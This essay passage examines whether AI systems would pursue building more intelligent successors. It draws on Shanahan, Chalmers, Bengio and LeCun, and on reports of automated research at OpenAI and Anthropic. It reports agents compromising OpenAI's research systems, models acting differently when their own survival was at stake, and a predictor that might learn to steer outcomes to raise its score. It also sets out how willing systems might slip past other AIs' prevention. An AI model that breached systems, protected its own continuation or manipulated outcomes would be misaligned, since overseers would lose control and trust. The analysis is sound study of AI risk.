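Shanahan's argument begins with the difference between how things seem and how they are. Human infants and many animals can't draw this distinction, so he calls them non-reflective. Older children and adults can, which lets them test their ideas and discover mistakes. But someone who can be wrong about one thing can also wonder whether they are wrong about everything, as Descartes did and as viewers of *The Matrix* sometimes do. The doubter can then be certain only that they are thinking, and seems to be a private self cut off from the world. Philosophers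 since Descartes have argued about how that self and the world are related.

Shanahan calls people who have had this thought "reflective" and people who could have it but haven't "pre-reflective". Even people who have never read philosophy plan for their future and fear their own extinction, which he takes as signs of a hard boundary between self and other.

A post-reflective mind would have thought through these puzzles at length and given up the assumptions behind them. Shanahan finds hints of this in Wittgenstein's later philosophy and in Buddhism. In one Buddhist discourse, an ascetic asks the Buddha ten metaphysical questions, including whether there is life after death, and the Buddha declines to answer. A post-reflective mind could still tell itself from others for practical purposes. But it would not think of itself as a bounded thing that must either survive or perish, so questions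 about its survival would no longer matter much.

Shanahan thinks that few if any people have reached this condition, because evolution shaped human brains to promote the survival of the organism and its offspring. An artificial mind needn't have that history. To imagine one, he adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Campbell about an intelligent creature that frequently splits in two, like an amoeba, and frequently merges with others. After enough splitting and merging, it would make little sense to ask which creature did what. Campbell believed such creatures couldn't have first-person thoughts. Shanahan worried that constant interruptions would prevent them from having connected thoughts, so he gave his creatures stable periods between the splits and mergers.

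These creatures could do science together and would eventually come across Descartes's doubt, but they would more naturally conclude that there is thought than conclude, as he did, "I think". Shanahan points out that computers make it much easier to copy, split and join memories, so a society of AI systems might really work this way.

This shows at most that a post-reflective AI is conceivable. To argue that one is more likely, Shanahan suggests that creative intelligence may need a great many parallel processes working as an integrated whole. A system might be able to suffer if others can thwart its purposes and threaten its integrity. A reflective being that suffered could hope to be free of suffering altogether, and if it understood the post-reflective condition, it would have a motive to seek it. Shanahan sees "no reason to expect" that a post-reflective AI would want to procreate or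 modify itself. If every AI+ became post-reflective, the sequence would stop before AI++.

Shanahan says he is not making a prediction and that people may lack the concepts needed to understand the alternatives. The stages he describes aren't tied to levels of intelligence, so AI++ could arrive before any system became post-reflective. A human-level AI might also become post-reflective, since what matters is that it lacks a biological heritage. His argument also allows for any number of powerful, destructive AI systems that never get past the earlier stages.

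Chalmers found it striking that Shanahan's superintelligent beings held the Wittgensteinian and Buddhist views that Shanahan liked best. He joked that by the same reasoning, AI++ systems would certainly be dualists like him, who think consciousness is something over and above the physical world. He thought they would more likely have philosophical insights nobody had anticipated.

The joke is a little unfair, because Shanahan did argue for the path he described. But his argument depends on several claims about minds that are as disputed as dualism, and anyone who doubts one of them has little reason to expect AI systems to become post-reflective.

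Even if they did, losing the idea of a self would not mean losing every goal. It would remove some selfish motives for building a successor, such as wanting to live on through it. It would also remove the employee's motive for refusing, since a mind that doesn't care whether it survives won't mind being replaced. But some goals don't concern the self. In Mahayana Buddhism, a bodhisattva gives up the idea of a self and still takes on a very large project, vowing to free all beings from suffering. An AI with a similar vow might think a more intelligent successor would be better at fulfilling it.

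Current language models only partly fit Shanahan's argument. A company can run thousands of copies of the same model at once, and most stop when their conversations end, so they are a little like Campbell's creatures. But the models learned to write from people who constantly say "I" and worry about dying, and in tests by Zhang and colleagues, some of them behaved differently when their own fate was at stake.

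### Whether one willing system is enough

An argument that AI systems would not be inclined to pursue a transformative project has to apply to every system capable of it. Chalmers imagines a supporter of the intelligence explosion replying that a single AI+ (an AI with greater than human intelligence) is enough, as long as it greatly values creating more intelligent systems.

Simple arithmetic seems to support this reply. Suppose there are 50 AI+ systems, each with an independent 5% chance of being inclined to build a successor. The chance that at least one is inclined to do so is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

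The calculation depends heavily on the systems being independent. If all 50 are copies of one model, they may share whatever inclination its training produced, in which case the chance is only 5%. If five companies each run ten copies of their own model, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Real systems probably fall between full independence and perfect agreement, because companies train their models separately but use much of the same text and borrow one another's methods.

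Shared training also has a drawback. If one of 50 copies is willing to pursue a transformative project, the other 49 are too, whereas a willing system among 50 independent ones will usually be surrounded by unwilling ones that could report or obstruct it.

Chalmers thought the supporter might well be right if the willing AI+ came first. If it came later, others could already be in a position to control it. When exactly one of the 50 is willing and they arrive in random order, the chance that it comes first is 2%. The table below shows how much prevention could help if the existing systems stopped four out of five willing newcomers.

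| Assumption about the 50 systems | Chance that at least one is willing and goes unstopped |
|---|---|
| Independent, with no prevention | 92% |
| Five groups of ten, each group sharing one inclination, with no prevention | 23% |
| All sharing one inclination, with no prevention | 5% |
| Independent, and others stop 80% of the willing ones | 39% |
| The same prevention, with 50 new independent systems every year for ten years | 99% |

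If new systems keep arriving, prevention that works most of the time therefore only delays a transformative project. These figures also cover only whether systems would be inclined to try, not whether they would succeed. A willing system would still need chips, electricity, data and enough skill, and a shortage of any of these could stop it even if nobody was trying to.

A system with no goals would not build a successor, but it would also have no motive to stop another system from building one. So someone who thinks disembodied AI systems generally have no goals can't rely on them to stop one that does, unless people have told them to.

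The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", an AI+ instructed to monitor and prevent further attempts to build AI+ until people understood the risks better. Chalmers thought this deserved serious consideration but saw a problem with timing. A nanny is harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence, so by the time it was ready, a more intelligent ordinary system would probably exist. Avoiding this might take a worldwide project with far more resources than any rival, and even then a single breakaway project could finish first.

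### Limited and open-ended goals

The possible source of a 5% inclination depends partly on whether a system's goal can ever be finished. An agent with a limited goal, such as making a million paperclips, has nothing more to do once it succeeds. Making as many paperclips as possible is an open-ended goal, because one more is always an improvement.

Suppose an agent has machinery that is certain to make a million paperclips. It could instead design a successor able to make a billion. But the successor might turn out to want something else, take over the machinery and make no paperclips at all. If the agent's goal is a million paperclips, a successor can't improve on what the agent would achieve alone and might ruin it, so the agent should leave the idea alone. If its goal is as many paperclips as possible, and *p* is the chance that the successor shares this goal, the agent should build it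 whenever

*p* × 1,000,000,000 > 1,000,000

This holds whenever *p* is more than one in a thousand, so a system with an open-ended goal may judge even a very unreliable successor to be worth the risk.

Chalmers gives reasons to take seriously the risk that an AI's successor won't share its values. Even if every system tried to pass on its values, the design could go wrong, or an emergency might leave no time to get the values right. Hume also thought that reason doesn't determine what anyone values, while Kant thought that some values are more rational than others. Chalmers leans towards Hume, but if Kant was right, a sufficiently intelligent successor might reject its maker's values as irrational. An AI that wanted to make paperclips and thought Kant might be right would therefore have some reason to hesitate before building such a successor.

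A limited goal can still lead to a large project if it is hard enough. If an agent with one theorem to prove had already tried everything it knew, designing a better mathematician might be its best chance, but doing so would waste time if it expected to find the proof within days. Most everyday requests, such as booking a flight, can be completed without a superintelligence. The more limited and achievable an agent's tasks are, the less reason it has to pursue a transformative project.

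Shanahan adds that a system could transform the world without being intelligent. He imagines a powerful but stupid one that releases tiny self-replicating machines, which turn carbon molecules into paperclips. Such a system would do this without any interests or understanding.

### Motives that people supply

People can supply the motive for a transformative project, so a system doesn't need interests of its own to take one up. A bulldozer, for example, is used to build a motorway because people want the motorway. The reconstructed argument depends on the contrary assumption that a system takes up such a project only if some interest of its own moves it.

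Chalmers considered AI systems that answer questions or carry out assigned tasks but have no goals of their own. He thought they would probably pose fewer risks than autonomous systems, at least under "a responsible controller", and could be a useful step towards more independent ones. He doubted that people would stop there, because someone would eventually build systems with minds more like ours, if only by simulating a brain. He also described how an irresponsible controller could build a "singularity bomb", an AI+ designed to seek the planet's destruction and to create ever more intelligent systems until one of them achieves it.

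Shanahan starts by accepting, for the sake of argument, that a human-level AI "will be motivated, or used, to create" its successors. That assumption also allows for people supplying the motive. If people can use a human-level AI this way, they might also be able to use a post-reflective AI+. It might never think of building an AI++ by itself, but it would have no obvious reason to refuse if somebody asked.

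OpenAI is already using AI in this way. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

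By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human research work. They wrote code, monitored training runs and fixed broken research software so well that one team of human troubleshooters stopped holding office hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People set the research priorities, chose which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

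OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), examined where the agents still performed unevenly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

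The agents' part in choosing ideas is smaller but seems to be growing. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement. When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the researchers credited people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

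At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In one example from Anthropic, Claude found a fault in a software pipeline, fixed it and tested the fix, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, although this was not a controlled experiment.

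These agents are already helping to build more intelligent successors, and nothing in the reports suggests that they do it because they want successors. The companies want the successors, and the agents are given tasks such as finding out why a training run crashed. This is strong evidence that an AI can contribute to a transformative project without having an interest in it. It is much weaker evidence about whether a system would start such a project on its own initiative, because the agents didn't choose this one and people still set its direction.

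Giving an agent a goal also doesn't guarantee that it will do only what people intended. On July 20, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its own research systems. It then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards.

The pause was a small, deliberate motivational defeater on the human side, and its aftermath suggests that a larger one might be hard to maintain. In August, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run the Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. The restriction had its intended effect on Astra-class models, whose assigned computing power for this kind of training fell by 59.2% in the following week. But researchers gave more computing power to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so total use hardly changed.

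Some of the people who supply the motive for transformative projects have doubts about pursuing them. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. He published this at about the same time as OpenAI described how much its agents were speeding up its research. People can therefore have doubts about a project and carry on anyway, especially if they expect their competitors to do the same.

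### Bengio, LeCun and AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio thinks the safest approach is to build AI without goals. In January he told Fortune (2026) that he was "now very confident" that people could build AI systems without hidden goals. He calls his design Scientist AI and is developing it at LawZero, an organisation he helped create. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compared it to the laws of physics, which can be used to make predictions but have no preferred outcome.

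An ordinary language model's answers reflect what some person or character would say. Bengio wants to rewrite the training data so that verified facts and people's claims have different forms. The model might then learn that an engineer said a bridge was safe without learning that it is safe. If a user asked how likely the bridge is to be safe, the model should give its best estimate from the evidence rather than imitate an engineer. Bengio says such a system may withhold what it knows but won't lie.

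In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described this as building honesty into AI and argued that safety would follow from honesty. Wiblin, the interviewer, compared the resulting predictor to a weather model, which forecasts the weather without preferring any outcome. Bengio would use the predictor first as a guardrail and later as the basis for an agent.

Bengio presented the proposal at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. According to Aktagon's summary of his talk in *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he argued that telling AI systems to be helpful and harmless isn't enough, and that a predictor's answers should not depend on the effects they would have. People would decide how to use the answers.

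In a post reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), Yann LeCun replied, "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective." He agreed with Bengio that language models are unsafe, but thought this was because they have no objectives and only imitate the people who wrote their training text. He recommended "the exact opposite", which was to give AI systems goals and build them so that they can do nothing except fulfil those goals, within guardrails they cannot break. He calls this objective-driven AI.

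They have more in common than "exact opposite" suggests, because LeCun also wants AI that predicts well. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying he couldn't imagine building agents that can't predict the consequences of their actions. He would add a goal for judging those consequences. According to The Decoder, he even defines emotion as the anticipation of outcomes, so a machine that could tell whether an action would help or hinder its goal would have something functionally equivalent to emotion. Boden would presumably have said that this kind of emotion involves no feeling.

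LeCun's claim about usefulness is too strong if an objective means an outcome that the system tries to bring about. Weather forecasts are useful to farmers, but forecasting programs don't try to change the weather. The claim is more plausible if the objective used in training counts, but then it doesn't count against Bengio, whose predictor also has a training objective. Training rewards the predictor for accuracy without giving it a preference about what happens in the world.

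It may be difficult to keep prediction separate from influence on the world. If people trusted a predictor enough to withdraw their savings whenever it forecast that a bank would fail, the forecast could cause the failure. A predictor rewarded in training simply for being right might come to favour such forecasts, and it would then be influencing the world to improve its score. This is why Bengio insists that the predictions must not depend on their consequences. Comparing the predictor to the laws of physics doesn't settle whether training can ensure this in a very capable system, because the laws of physics aren't a product of training.

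LeCun's design has a different weakness. A machine that must fulfil its goal is only as safe as the goal and guardrails that people write for it. The penalty in the coffee example failed when it covered the off switch but not the kitchen door, and guardrails for a more capable machine would have to cover many more possible actions. A machine that could only pursue its goal would also try to create a more intelligent successor if its owner set that goal.

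Bengio's predictor would not pursue a transformative project, but it could still help with one. A company could ask it which change to the company's training code would most improve its next model, make the change, and then ask again. If a short program asked the questions and made the changes, the program and the predictor together would behave like an agent with an open-ended goal, although the predictor itself would not care about the result.
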